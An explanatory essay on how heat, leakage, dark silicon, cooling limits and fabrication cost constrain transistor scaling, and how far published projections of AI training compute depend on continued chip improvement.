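# Heat and fabrication cost as limits on transistor scaling, and what they mean for projections of AI compute

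## What do projections of AI compute assume about chips?

Transistor scaling means making the switches on a computer chip smaller with each generation, so that more of them fit into the same area. It has gone on for about sixty years, and for most of that time it made computing both faster and cheaper. AI developers have relied on it too, because they train their systems with amounts of arithmetic that would have been unaffordable on earlier hardware. People have long argued that scaling must end, either because denser circuits produce more heat than a chip can dissipate or because each new generation of factory costs too much. Many AI forecasts assume that the computation behind it will keep growing for years, and those forecasts may be too high if scaling fails. The size of the error depends on how much of the expected growth comes from better transistors, and a good deal of it comes from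 other sources.

### From transistor to fab

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. The voltage at one terminal, the gate, controls whether current flows between two others. Large networks of these switches store data and do arithmetic. A fingernail-sized chip contains billions of them, according to *The building blocks of technology*, a primer from ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print circuits onto silicon.

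Manufacturers make chips on a wafer, a thin disc sliced from purified silicon. They build the circuits in layers. For each layer, they project a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, etch along the pattern and deposit new material. One wafer holds hundreds of copies of the same design, according to imec's *How are microchips made?*, though fewer large AI chips fit. Each copy, once cut out, is called a die. A single flaw in the wrong place can ruin a die, and a larger die is more likely to have such a flaw. The share of dies that work is called the yield. The manufacturer pays for the whole wafer whatever its yield, so a lower yield makes each working die more expensive.

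The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that a fab, the plant where chips are made, typically takes three to five years to build. Few companies can run a leading-edge fab. Nvidia, the main designer of the graphics processors (GPUs) that developers use to train AI, owns no fabs and pays Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make its chips. TSMC did 90 percent of the world's advanced chip manufacturing in 2024, according to Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026).

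A process node is a generation of chipmaking technology, such as TSMC's N3, N2 or A14. Until the mid-1990s, according to Samuel K. Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense*, a node's name gave the length of a transistor's gate, which was about half the spacing of the wires above it. Each generation cut these lengths by 30 percent, so a transistor took up roughly half the area (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5) and transistor density, the number of transistors per unit of area, doubled. Later the names stopped matching the dimensions. At Intel's 22-nanometre node of 2011, the gates were 26 nanometres long and the half-spacing of the wires was 40 nanometres (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). Because node names no longer measure a physical length, their approach towards zero is not evidence that transistor scaling is about to end.

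### Moore's law, by density and by cost

People usually state Moore's law as a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, but Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, started from the cost of each component. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), he reasoned that adding components to a piece of silicon makes each one cheaper, because the silicon and its package cost about the same as before, until falling yields push the cost per component back up. At any given time, therefore, a certain number of components per circuit minimizes the cost of each. That number was about 50 in 1965. Moore estimated that it was doubling every year and projected that it would reach 65,000 in 1975. He had five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. EEJournal notes that he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years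 a decade later.

The law therefore has a density form (transistors per unit of area keep doubling) and an economic form (the cost of a transistor keeps falling). One line of arithmetic connects them:

cost per transistor = cost per unit of chip area ÷ transistors per unit of chip area

As long as a square centimetre of finished chip cost about the same from one generation to the next, the two forms of the law were equivalent, because doubling the density roughly halved the cost per transistor. Once the cost of that area rises, the cost per transistor falls more slowly than density grows. If both density and the cost of the area double, the chip is better, but each transistor costs the same as before.

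Whether Moore's law has ended depends on whether it refers to transistor density or cost per transistor. Density is still improving, but more slowly. TSMC expects A14, which it plans to produce in volume in 2028, to be about 20 percent denser than N2, which entered volume production at the end of 2025. A slide reported in Hardwareluxx's *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund* gives 25 percent over N2P, a variant of N2. These are the manufacturer's own figures for a process that is not yet in production, and even at face value they represent a small gain for more than two years, since a full node step once doubled density. The cost trend broke much earlier. Stanford University dates the levelling-off of cost per transistor to around 2012, based on a chart from a 2019 industry presentation. The chart's data end in about 2016, so it is decent evidence for when the trend broke but weak evidence for what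 a transistor costs now.

### One quantity and three ways to account for it

Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying and adding numbers. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP ("floating-point" is a way of storing numbers with fractional parts), and FLOP/s is the number of these a chip does per second. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers. *Estimation*, the research institute Epoch AI's guide to its database of AI models, does not adjust for number format, so the same number of FLOPs in its figures can represent different amounts of useful work.

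Training compute is the total FLOP that go into the final version of a model. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues estimate it from hardware with a formula that comes close to being a definition:

**training compute = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of peak achieved × duration**

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so projections count only a share of their peak performance. In large training runs, this share is typically 30 to 50 percent, according to Epoch AI.

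In a 2024 study of whether AI training could keep growing to 2030, Epoch AI put the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, from 16,000 H100s running for 72 days. At a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, the chips could have done 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, so they ran at about 40 percent of peak.

The same run can be described by its power. A watt is one joule of energy per second, so watts multiplied by FLOP per joule give FLOP/s, and multiplying by the duration gives the total. Epoch AI counts 1,700 watts for each H100, including its share of networking and cooling, or 27 megawatts for the whole cluster. Or it can be described by its money: dollars multiplied by FLOP per dollar. At Epoch AI's price of roughly $30,000 for an H100, the chips cost some $480 million. (This charges their full price to a single run. They went on working afterwards, and an accountant would charge the run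 only its share.)

| Account | Formula | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | number × FLOP/s per chip × share of peak × seconds | 16,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 6.2 million |
| Power | watts × FLOP per joule × seconds | 27 million × 2.4 × 10¹¹ × 6.2 million |
| Money | dollars × FLOP per dollar | 480 million × 8.3 × 10¹⁶ |

Each row comes to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP because each describes the same chips doing the same work, so it would be a mistake to multiply the rows together. If Nvidia releases a chip that does twice the FLOP/s at the same price and wattage, then FLOP/s per chip, FLOP per joule and FLOP per dollar all double. A lab that replaces its chips one for one gets only twice the compute, whereas multiplying the three gains would give eight times.

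Accounting for chips, power and money separately is useful when one of them is scarce. A developer needs all three at once, so the scarcest limits the size of a training run. In its study, Epoch AI estimated the largest run that the power supply would allow and the largest that chip production would allow, and judged power to be the tighter limit.

### The assumptions inside the projections

The same study extended the existing trend to a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, 5,000 times Llama's. It assumed that GPUs' FLOP/s per watt would keep growing 1.28-fold a year, a fourfold gain by the end of the decade. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would bring a further factor of two, and longer runs a factor of three. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. The study also assumed that output of GPU dies would grow by 30 to 100 percent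 a year while output of leading-edge wafers grew by only 5 to 20 percent. GPU output can grow faster than wafer output because it started from a small base. The two million H100s expected for 2024 would have taken about 5 percent of TSMC's 5-nanometre capacity.

In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) projected the world's stock of AI hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. Dean projected that the stock would grow 2.25-fold a year, with a factor of 1.35 from more efficient chips and 1.65 from making more of them. Dean measures efficiency per unit of chip area, so a chip does not count as more efficient just because it is larger. Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin GPU to deliver six times the FLOP/s of an H100, with a factor of 2.4 from using more silicon and the remaining 2.5 from efficiency gains over three years.

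The essay *Slowdown After 2028* projects compute from budgets and the amount of compute each dollar buys. It projects that the compute of training systems will grow 3.55-fold a year while budgets rise, and 1.4-fold a year, the rate at which price-performance improves, once budgets stop rising.

These projections assume that chip performance improves each year by a factor of 1.28 per watt, 1.35 per unit of area and 1.4 per dollar. These gains overlap heavily, and multiplying them would imply a 2.4-fold annual improvement, which nobody has claimed. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, using later data, gives a slightly higher rate for performance per dollar, 1.49-fold a year since 2023. All of these rates are measured on finished chips, so they combine the effects of smaller transistors, better circuit design and, in some measures, shorter number formats. The trends alone don't show how much of the improvement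 would continue if transistors stopped shrinking. Dean tries to isolate one step, and credits the move from TSMC's N4 process to N3 with a factor of 1.7.

Chip improvement of any kind also accounts for only part of the growth in training compute. Moore's law, a doubling every two years, amounts to 1.41-fold growth a year. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that the compute of the largest training runs has doubled roughly four times as fast over the past decade. The rest of the growth had to come from using more chips and running them for longer.

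### Where heat and cost enter

Moore raised the problem of heat in 1965 and thought it could be solved. A chip is flat, so every component is close to a surface that can be cooled, and smaller circuits have less electrical charge to move, so they can run faster for the same power per unit of area. This held for decades because voltage shrank in step with the transistor, a pattern known as Dennard scaling.

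The modern heat argument starts from the failure of that rule. Every transistor turns some energy into heat when it switches. If density now rises faster than the energy per switch falls, each new generation produces more heat per square centimetre. Silicon works only up to a certain temperature, and a cooling system can remove only so much heat. Past that point, a designer who adds transistors must slow them down or leave some switched off, so the extra density adds no computation. In the identity, this argument applies to FLOP/s per chip and FLOP per joule. It can also apply to the number of chips, but only indirectly, because a site with a fixed supply of electricity can run fewer chips if each draws more power.

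Fabrication costs could limit the growth of AI compute even without a physical limit on transistor scaling. Each generation of chips requires more expensive machines and a more expensive fab, and the manufacturer has to recover that money from the wafers it sells. Once the cost of a wafer rises as fast as its transistor density, transistors stop getting cheaper, and twice the computation costs twice as much. A new fab may also come to cost more than customers will pay for its output, in which case nobody will build it. These costs affect two terms in projections of AI compute, FLOP per dollar and the number of chips.

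According to a Stanford University review, Nvidia's rack of 72 GPUs is extremely expensive and dissipates ten times as much power as systems from a few years ago, because the industry can no longer cut power and fabrication cost as quickly as it once did. But the rack is also much faster than its predecessors, which one would not expect from the heat or cost argument alone.

### Transistors, chips and total compute

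Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three claims as one: that transistors will stop improving, that chips will stop improving, and that total compute will stop growing. People often cite evidence for the first claim as if it settled the third.

Training compute can keep growing after transistors stop improving, because chip designs can still improve and labs can use more chips for longer. In a hypothetical case, a lab trains a model on 10,000 chips for 50 days. Three years later, transistors have the same size, speed, energy use and price, but designers have rearranged the chip's circuits to suit AI arithmetic. Each chip now does 1.5 times the FLOP/s with the same amount of silicon and power. If the lab buys 40,000 of these chips and trains for 75 days at the same share of peak FLOP/s, its training compute rises by 4 × 1.5 × 1.5, or ninefold. Without the redesign, it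 would still rise sixfold.

Transistors might also keep shrinking without chips improving, if heat forces designers to leave the additional transistors idle. Total compute could level off even with excellent chips if developers ran out of money or electricity.

The lab now pays for four times as many chips and uses four times the power. Another fourfold increase in compute would take 160,000 chips, and the one after that 640,000. Better transistors used to provide part of each increase at no extra cost. Once transistors stop improving and designers have used up the gains from rearranging circuits, each further doubling of compute in a run of fixed length takes twice as many chips, twice the power and twice the money.

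## Why did smaller transistors stop running cooler?

Dennard scaling kept the heat from each square centimetre of a chip roughly constant for about thirty years. It broke down in the mid-2000s, when the supply voltage (the voltage a circuit runs on) stopped falling in proportion to the transistor's dimensions. Transistors have kept shrinking and still use less energy with each new node, but the saving per transistor no longer offsets the extra transistors in the same area.

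### Switching power

A circuit represents a 1 or a 0 by the presence or absence of electric charge on a transistor's gate and on the wires attached to it. Their capacitance, C, is the amount of charge they hold per volt. To bring them up to the supply voltage V, the power supply delivers a charge of CV at V volts, which takes an energy of CV². Half of that energy turns into heat on the way in, because the charge flows through a resistance, and the other half turns into heat when the circuit discharges again. One full cycle therefore releases CV² of heat. If the chip's clock ticks f times a second, and on average a fraction α of the circuit goes through a cycle at each tick, the power is

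**P = αCV²f**

The H100 has 80 billion transistors, a clock speed of 1.83 gigahertz (billion ticks per second) and a power of 700 watts, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). The paper puts a typical activity α at around 10 percent. At that activity, the chip's transistors go through a total of about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switching cycles a second. If all the power went into switching, each cycle of one transistor and its wiring would use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules.

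Voltage affects power more than the other terms do because the formula squares it. Halving the capacitance or the clock speed halves the power, while halving the voltage cuts it to a quarter.

### Dennard's rule

In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM (1974) worked out how to shrink a transistor without changing the way it behaves. They divided every length, including the thickness of the insulating layer under the gate, by the same factor, κ. They also divided the voltages by κ and increased the concentration of the impurities that control how silicon conducts by the same factor. The electric field inside a transistor is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same, and electrons move at the same speed. They have a shorter distance to cover, so the transistor switches κ times faster.

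The group tested the rule by building transistors at two scales, with κ = 5. The gate insulator went from 100 nanometres thick to 20, and the threshold voltage, at which the transistor turns on, fell from about 2 volts to 0.4. When they plotted the small device's current and voltage on axes reduced fivefold, the curves nearly coincided with those of the large one. They thought the exact match in current was partly luck, since they did not know the devices' exact length.

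The effect on heat follows from the power formula. Capacitance is proportional to area divided by the thickness of the insulator, so it falls by κ² ÷ κ, or κ. Voltage squared falls by κ², and frequency rises by κ. The power of one transistor therefore changes by

(1/κ) × (1/κ²) × κ = 1/κ²

The area of the transistor also falls by a factor of κ², so the power density, the heat per unit of area, does not change. Dennard and colleagues wrote that "the cooling problem is essentially unchanged" however many circuits a designer adds to a chip of a given size.

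Under the old scaling rule, a full node step had a κ of about 1.4. It gave twice as many transistors in the same area, each 1.4 times as fast, for the same total power, so the chip could do about 2.7 times (κ³) as much switching per joule. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues write in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that manufacturers never followed the rule exactly, but that for thirty years chip designers could count on the next process to fix a design that missed its targets.

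If the voltage stays fixed while everything else shrinks, the saving disappears. Capacitance still falls by a factor of κ, but V² no longer falls. The outcome depends on whether the manufacturer still raises the clock speed.

| Change per generation | Voltage falls by κ | Voltage fixed, clock rises by κ | Voltage fixed, clock held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 1/κ | 1/κ | 1/κ |
| Voltage squared | 1/κ² | 1 | 1 |
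| Frequency | κ | κ | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 1/κ² | 1 | 1/κ |
| Transistors per unit of area | κ² | κ² | κ² |
| Power density | 1 | κ² | κ |
| Power density at κ = 1.4 | unchanged | about 2 times | 1.4 times |

After three such generations, a chip would give off 2.7 times as much heat per square centimetre if its clock speed stayed constant, and more than seven times as much if its clock speed kept rising.

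### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor's speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold voltage, because that gap drives the current. Lowering the supply voltage without lowering the threshold makes the transistor slower. Dennard's rule therefore requires both to fall together, but the threshold can't fall far before the transistor stops turning off properly.

Below the threshold, a transistor still conducts a little. Electrons need a certain energy to get across the channel, and the gate controls how high that barrier is. At any temperature above absolute zero, a few electrons have enough energy to cross anyway, and their number falls exponentially as the barrier rises. At best, the current changes tenfold for every

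(kT/q) × ln 10

volts on the gate, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and q the charge of an electron. At room temperature this comes to 60 millivolts. Real transistors need somewhat more, since the gate's control over the barrier is imperfect. The expression contains no length, so making the transistor smaller does not reduce it.

Lowering the threshold by 100 millivolts therefore multiplies leakage, the current through a switched-off transistor, by 10^(100/60), or about 46. Suppose a chip running at 1 volt uses 99 watts for switching and loses 1 watt to leakage. Its designers lower both the supply and the threshold by 0.1 volts and keep the clock speed. Switching power falls to 80 watts (99 × 0.9²), but leakage power rises to about 42 (1 × 46 × 0.9). The chip now uses 122 watts instead of 100, so it runs hotter.

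Dennard and colleagues had already pointed out that the current below threshold does not scale, and they considered dividing the absolute temperature by κ as well. With κ = 1.4, one step would require running a chip at about −59 °C, and the next at −120 °C. They rejected the idea because electrons move more easily through cold silicon, which would upset the rest of the scaling. In 1974 leakage was mainly a worry for memory chips, which hold their data as charge that can leak away. It was too small a part of a processor's power to matter.

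Leakage current through switched-off transistors became important once threshold voltages had fallen by a large factor. The insulator under the gate was a second obstacle. It had become so thin that electrons tunnelled through it, so manufacturers could not keep thinning it at the old rate. According to Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2013), in *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era*, Dennard scaling stopped at the 90-nanometre node. Transistor area continued to halve with each generation, but power per transistor fell more slowly.

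Voltage cuts soon fell far short of what Dennard's rule required. Hardavellas (2012) reports in *The Rise and Fall of Dark Silicon* that transistor counts rose tenfold over roughly the decade to 2012, while supply voltage fell by only 30 percent. If the whole increase in transistor count had come from shrinking, Dennard's rule would have required a voltage cut of 68 percent. With a cut of only 30 percent and a constant clock speed, power density would have risen by about half. If clock speeds had kept rising at the old rate, it would have risen almost fivefold.

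Supply voltages are now around 0.7 volts. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that the practical minimum is about 0.5 volts, with 0.2 needed to keep leakage acceptable and 0.3 to drive enough current. Going from 0.7 to 0.5 volts would halve the switching energy, but the old scaling reduced it by more than that in a single generation.

### Slower clocks and more cores

Clock speed was the easiest to give up of the three terms a designer could still control. Clock speeds rose with each generation of processor through the 1980s and 1990s, then levelled off in the mid-2000s. Intel's high-end Nehalem processor of 2008 ran at 3.2 gigahertz. The H100, which came out more than a decade later and does far more arithmetic, runs at little more than half that speed.

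From 2004, the industry improved performance mainly by using the additional transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. Two slower cores can do more work than one fast core on the same power, because a slower circuit can run at a lower voltage. In an idealised case, a designer replaces one core with two and lowers voltage and frequency to 80 percent of their old values. Each core then uses 0.8² × 0.8, or 51 percent, of the old power, so the pair does 1.6 times the work on about the same power as the single core. Designers can't repeat this indefinitely, because the supply voltage cannot fall much further.

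A second core is also useless to a program that cannot divide its work. If a fraction p of a program can run in parallel on N cores and the rest must run on one, the speedup is

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/N)

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a program that can't run in parallel limits how much faster it runs on more cores. A program that is 95 percent parallel runs about 17 times faster on 100 cores than on one, and no more than 20 times faster on any number of cores. Training an AI model suits many cores unusually well because most of the work is multiplying large grids of numbers, and the chip can calculate many entries of the result at once.

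### The leakage that did not take over

While voltages were still falling, leakage grew much faster than switching power. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that leakage rose from about 0.01 percent of switching power at the 1-micrometre node to about 10 percent at the 100-nanometre node, a thousandfold increase in the ratio as dimensions shrank tenfold. Industry planners extrapolated this trend and projected that leakage would account for most of a processor's power by the late 2000s. They published this projection in the early-2000s editions of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), a shared forecast that chipmakers used to coordinate their research.

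The projection was wrong. A 2013 study found that most power still went into switching, and a 2014 study put leakage at less than 2 percent of a processor's energy.

The usual explanation is a new type of transistor, the FinFET. In the older planar transistor, the gate lies flat on top of the silicon and controls the current near the surface, but some current can leak through deeper down, where the gate's influence is weak. In a FinFET, the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate on three sides, so no part of the channel is far from the gate.

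Ho and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chip that has 80 billion transistors, as the H100 does. If each transistor leaked 10 nanoamperes, as some planar transistors do, the chip would lose 520 watts to leakage before doing any work. If each leaked as little as a FinFET did in one set of measurements, the chip would lose 0.01 watts. The two leakage figures come from different studies of different devices, and manufacturers offer leakier transistors where speed matters, so a real H100 surely loses more than 0.01 watts. Even so, the FinFET removed a problem that would have made such a chip impractical.

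But FinFETs only became common in the 2010s, so they can't explain why leakage didn't dominate by the end of the 2000s. Until then, manufacturers had largely controlled leakage by no longer lowering the threshold voltage, which meant accepting higher switching power. The roadmap's trend was based on voltages continuing to fall, but they stopped falling once leakage became a serious problem.

The FinFET did not restore Dennard scaling either. It moves a transistor closer to the ideal minimum of 60 millivolts per tenfold change in current, but cannot go below it. If a better design cuts leakage tenfold, the manufacturer can lower the threshold voltage by about 60 millivolts, but only once, whereas Dennard's rule requires a voltage cut of about 30 percent in every generation.

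### Dark silicon

If power density rises with each generation and cooling does not improve, part of the chip may have to stay switched off. *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon* (MIRI, 2013), an interview with the lead author of the best-known study of this problem, defines dark silicon as the fraction of a chip that "needs to be powered off at all times due to power constraints". This is a stricter condition than being idle, because most transistors in a working chip do not switch at any given clock tick but still have power and can switch at the next one.

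The study itself, Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, projected processor performance over five generations, from the 45-nanometre node to an 8-nanometre node that they expected between 2018 and 2024. They combined three models:

- The transistor model had an optimistic version, from the ITRS, and a conservative one. In the optimistic version, clock speed rose 31 percent per node and power per core fell 35 percent. In the conservative version the figures were 6 and 23 percent.
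- The core model described the best trade-offs between a core's speed, power and area. They fitted it to 20 Intel and AMD processors at 45 nanometres.
- The multicore model predicted how fast a chip with a given set of cores would run 12 real programs, for tasks such as video encoding and fluid simulation. It took account of memory delays and of how much of each program could run in parallel.

They then searched for the best chip at each node within a fixed budget of 125 watts and 111 square millimetres, the power and area used by the four cores of a Nehalem processor. They added cores one at a time until the chip ran out of power or area, or until another core no longer helped, and counted any leftover area as dark.

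On the optimistic figures, 21 percent of the chip was dark at 22 nanometres and more than 50 percent at 8 nanometres. The study gives only that lower bound for 8 nanometres, though people often quote the forecast as 50 to 80 percent. The average program ran 7.9 times faster at 8 nanometres, compared with 32 times faster if speed had doubled in each generation. On the conservative figures, it ran 3.7 times faster.

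In the transistor model, 32 times as many of the same cores fit into the same area at 8 nanometres as at 45. Under the optimistic figures, each core uses 12 percent of its original power at full speed, so running them all would take 3.8 times the power budget. That excess comes from the clock, which runs at nearly four times its old speed. At the old speed, all the cores together would use about as much power as the original four, and none would need to be dark. Under the conservative figures, the supply voltage falls by only 16 percent over five generations, so running all the cores would take more than five times the budget even at the old clock speed.

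Much of the silicon was dark because many programs could not use the additional cores, and power was not the main reason. When Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues raised the power budget from 125 to 500 watts, eight of the twelve programs still ran no more than ten times faster. More parallel software alone would not have been enough. With programs that were 99 percent parallel and the original 125-watt budget, most speedups still stopped at about 15 times.

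Within months, Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011) disputed this conclusion in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable*, arguing that designers did not have to leave part of a chip switched off. In their 2013 version, Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues themselves thought manufacturers were more likely to make smaller chips than to sell large ones with half the area switched off.

GPU makers instead built bigger chips that used more power. The H100 covers 814 square millimetres and uses 700 watts, more than five times the study's budget. That is about 86 watts per square centimetre averaged over the whole chip, compared with 113 for the Nehalem cores. The comparison favours the H100, because the Nehalem figure leaves out the cooler parts of the chip. Nvidia raised total power far more than power density by spreading the heat over more silicon and keeping the clock slow. Cooling also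 had to improve, because the cooling system has to remove all 700 watts from one package.

The 2011 study contained a hint of this. When the researchers applied their method to ray tracing, a graphics task that divides into a huge number of independent calculations, the best chip at 8 nanometres had 4,864 cores and only 8 percent of it was dark. AI training resembles ray tracing much more than it resembles the twelve programs, so the headline figure of more than 50 percent was never a good guide to AI chips. The researchers also noted that the power of real GPUs had been rising, while their model held it constant.

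The study was right that power would limit what designers could do with additional transistors, but its economic warning was less accurate. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues thought Moore's law might end within three to five years because customers would not pay for transistors they could not use. Customers with highly parallel work paid for them, and manufacturers are still introducing denser nodes fifteen years later.

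### From N2 to A14

TSMC's next full node, A14, shows how much a shrink now brings. In its predecessor, N2, the gate surrounds thin horizontal sheets of silicon on all sides, which gives it even better control than in a FinFET. A14 will use the second generation of these nanosheet transistors. Compared with N2, it will offer close to 20 percent more density and either 25 to 30 percent less power at the same speed or 10 to 15 percent more speed at the same power, chief executive C.C. Wei said on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in July.

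The choice determines what happens to power density. If the designer keeps the speed of N2, each transistor uses 70 to 75 percent of the power, and 1.2 times as many fit into the same area:

1.2 × 0.75 = 0.90 and 1.2 × 0.70 = 0.84

If the designer uses the smaller transistors to save power rather than to run faster, power density falls by 10 to 16 percent and the chip is easier to cool. If the designer takes the extra speed instead, each transistor uses as much power as before. Because 1.2 times as many transistors fit in the same area, power density then rises by about 20 percent.

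Under Dennard's rule, a 20 percent gain in density (a κ of about 1.1) would have made each transistor roughly 10 percent faster and cut its power by 17 percent, with power density unchanged. The designer would not have had to choose between speed and power savings. A14 offers a similar gain in speed, but with no reduction in power.

Density rises about 6 percent a year over the roughly three years between the two nodes, and at that rate it takes more than eleven years to double. A13, a refinement of A14 that TSMC plans for 2029, continues at a similar pace, cutting die area by just over 6 percent. Energy efficiency improves faster than density. Doing the same work with 25 to 30 percent less power means 33 to 43 percent more computation per joule, or 10 to 13 percent a year. If a designer chooses higher speed instead of lower power, efficiency rises only 3 to 5 percent a year.

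Independent engineers cannot check TSMC's claims until A14 products are on sale. By July, an internal test chip had reached "close to 90% device performance". N2 was only beginning to sell, and made up 3 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

Epoch AI's projection to 2030 assumes that FLOP/s per watt will rise 28 percent a year. Even if A14 meets its targets, improvements in the manufacturing process would raise it by only 10 to 13 percent a year, so more than half of the gain would have to come from how designers arrange the chip.

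## How much heat can be removed from an AI chip?

A chip turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, and it warms up until heat leaves as fast as the circuits produce it. How much heat can be removed depends on the path the heat takes, the temperature of the coolant and how hot the chip can safely get, so there is no fixed limit in watts per square centimetre. Rubin, Nvidia's newest GPU, gives off up to about 134 watts per square centimetre, more than 1.5 times as much as the H100. Laboratory devices have shed more than ten times as much as Rubin, but from a material that tolerates much higher temperatures than an AI chip does. Cooling has so far kept up with rising power in flat chips, but chips stacked on top of one another are much harder to cool.

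### From the transistor to the outside air

Heat starts in the thin layer of transistors on one face of the die and crosses the rest of the silicon, which is less than a millimetre thick. It then passes through a thermal interface material, a paste or soft metal that fills the gaps between the die and a metal lid. The lid spreads the heat sideways, and a second interface layer carries it into a heat sink (metal fins with air blowing through them) or a cold plate (a metal block with liquid running through it). In a liquid-cooled data centre, the warm liquid flows to a heat exchanger, where it heats a separate water circuit that runs outdoors. There, a dry cooler blows outside air across the pipes, or a cooling tower evaporates some of the water.

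Heat only flows along this path if each part is warmer than the next, and the difference grows in proportion to the power. The thermal resistance of the path is the total temperature rise per watt, so

**chip temperature = coolant temperature + thermal resistance × power**

In *Thermally-Aware System-Technology Co-Optimization for AI Systems*, Ray, Karfakis and colleagues calculated part of this resistance for a system modelled on Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor. They assumed that the package used 400 watts and that its surface was 38 degrees warmer than coolant at 45 °C, which gives a resistance from surface to coolant of 38 ÷ 400, or 0.095 degrees per watt. In their model, the 370 watts from the GPU die also pass through an interface layer 0.1 millimetres thick inside the package, which adds another 9 degrees. The die is then at about 92 °C, before counting the temperature rise across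 the silicon and the lid, and they treat 95 °C as its safe maximum. The H100's die is nearly the same size, so with the same cooling, its 700 watts would heat it to almost 130 °C.

Overheating rarely destroys a GPU, because the GPU lowers its voltage and clock speed when it gets too hot (thermal throttling). Throttling reduces performance, and long periods of it also age the chip faster, according to *ETCInfer* (2026).

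Memory is often more sensitive to heat than the GPU. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies beside the GPU. At higher temperatures, the charge that stores the data leaks away faster, so the memory must be refreshed more often, leaving less time to transfer data. In the model Ray and colleagues use, bandwidth falls by 9 percent above 85 °C and by 27 percent above 95 °C.

### Hot spots

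The H100's average of 86 watts per square centimetre is slightly too high, because it counts all 700 watts as heat from the die, although some of that power goes to the memory. The average also doesn't show hot spots, which matter most because one overheated block is enough to slow down the GPU. Arithmetic units at full load produce far more heat than the circuits around them.

In Ray and colleagues' model, the temperature difference across the interface layer is 20 degrees for every 100 watts per square centimetre of heat passing through it. At the H100's average heat flux, the difference is 17 degrees. At a spot with three times the average, it would be 52 degrees if all the heat went straight up. In practice, some of the heat spreads sideways through the silicon, which lowers the peak temperature, and thick silicon spreads it better than thin. *Opportunities and Challenges for 3D Systems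 and Their Design* (2025) compares two simulated chips with the same hot spot, and the one with silicon half as thick peaked about 50 degrees hotter.

A better interface material helps most where the heat is densest. One that conducts heat ten times as well cuts the 52 degrees to 5. According to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), Nvidia puts liquid metal between Rubin's lid and its cold plate. In simulations by Ray and colleagues, the tenfold improvement raised performance on AI workloads by up to 6.8 percent. Stronger cooling outside the package raised it by up to 12.5 percent. Better filler between the chips' connections made no measurable difference, partly because the copper in those connections already carries heat past the filler.

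### From air to water

The coolant also has to carry the heat away. The flow it needs is

flow = power ÷ (heat capacity per litre × temperature rise)

A litre of water absorbs about 4,200 joules for each degree it warms, and a litre of air absorbs about 1.2. To remove one kilowatt of heat with coolant that warms by 10 degrees, a cooling system has to move 1.4 litres of water or about 5,000 litres of air per minute.

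Fans can cool a single GPU but not a modern rack. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the cooling for a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs at 227 kilowatts. If the coolant warms by 10 degrees, removing that heat takes about 325 litres of water a minute, or 1.1 million litres of air. To pass through the front of a rack, roughly 0.6 metres wide and 2.2 metres high, that much air would have to move at about 50 kilometres an hour.

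Operators could spread the GPUs over more racks. Chu and colleagues report that Nvidia sold a lower-density version of Blackwell, its previous system, to customers whose buildings could not handle the full rack. But GPUs that train a model together exchange data constantly, and longer distances slow that exchange. AMD, Google and Amazon have also moved to rack-scale systems.

The table compares three generations of Nvidia hardware. *Cooling Channel Design Optimization for High Power Multi-Chip Packages* (2026) models a GB200, a Blackwell product, at 1,200 watts per GPU. For Rubin, Nvidia assumes 1,800 watts in its performance projections, and Chu and colleagues put the maximum at 2,300. Blackwell and Rubin GPUs each have two dies, each close to 858 square millimetres, the largest area a chipmaking machine can print at once. The thermal resistance column gives the highest value that would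 keep the chip no hotter than 95 °C with coolant at 45 °C.

| | H100 | GB200 (Blackwell) | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power per GPU | 700 W | 1,200 W | 1,800 to 2,300 W |
| Average heat per cm² | 86 W | 70 W | 105 to 134 W |
| Highest thermal resistance (degrees per watt) | 0.071 | 0.042 | 0.028 to 0.022 |
| Power per 72-GPU rack | not sold in this form | over 100 kW | up to 227 kW |
| Cooling | air or liquid | liquid | liquid only, entering at 45 °C |

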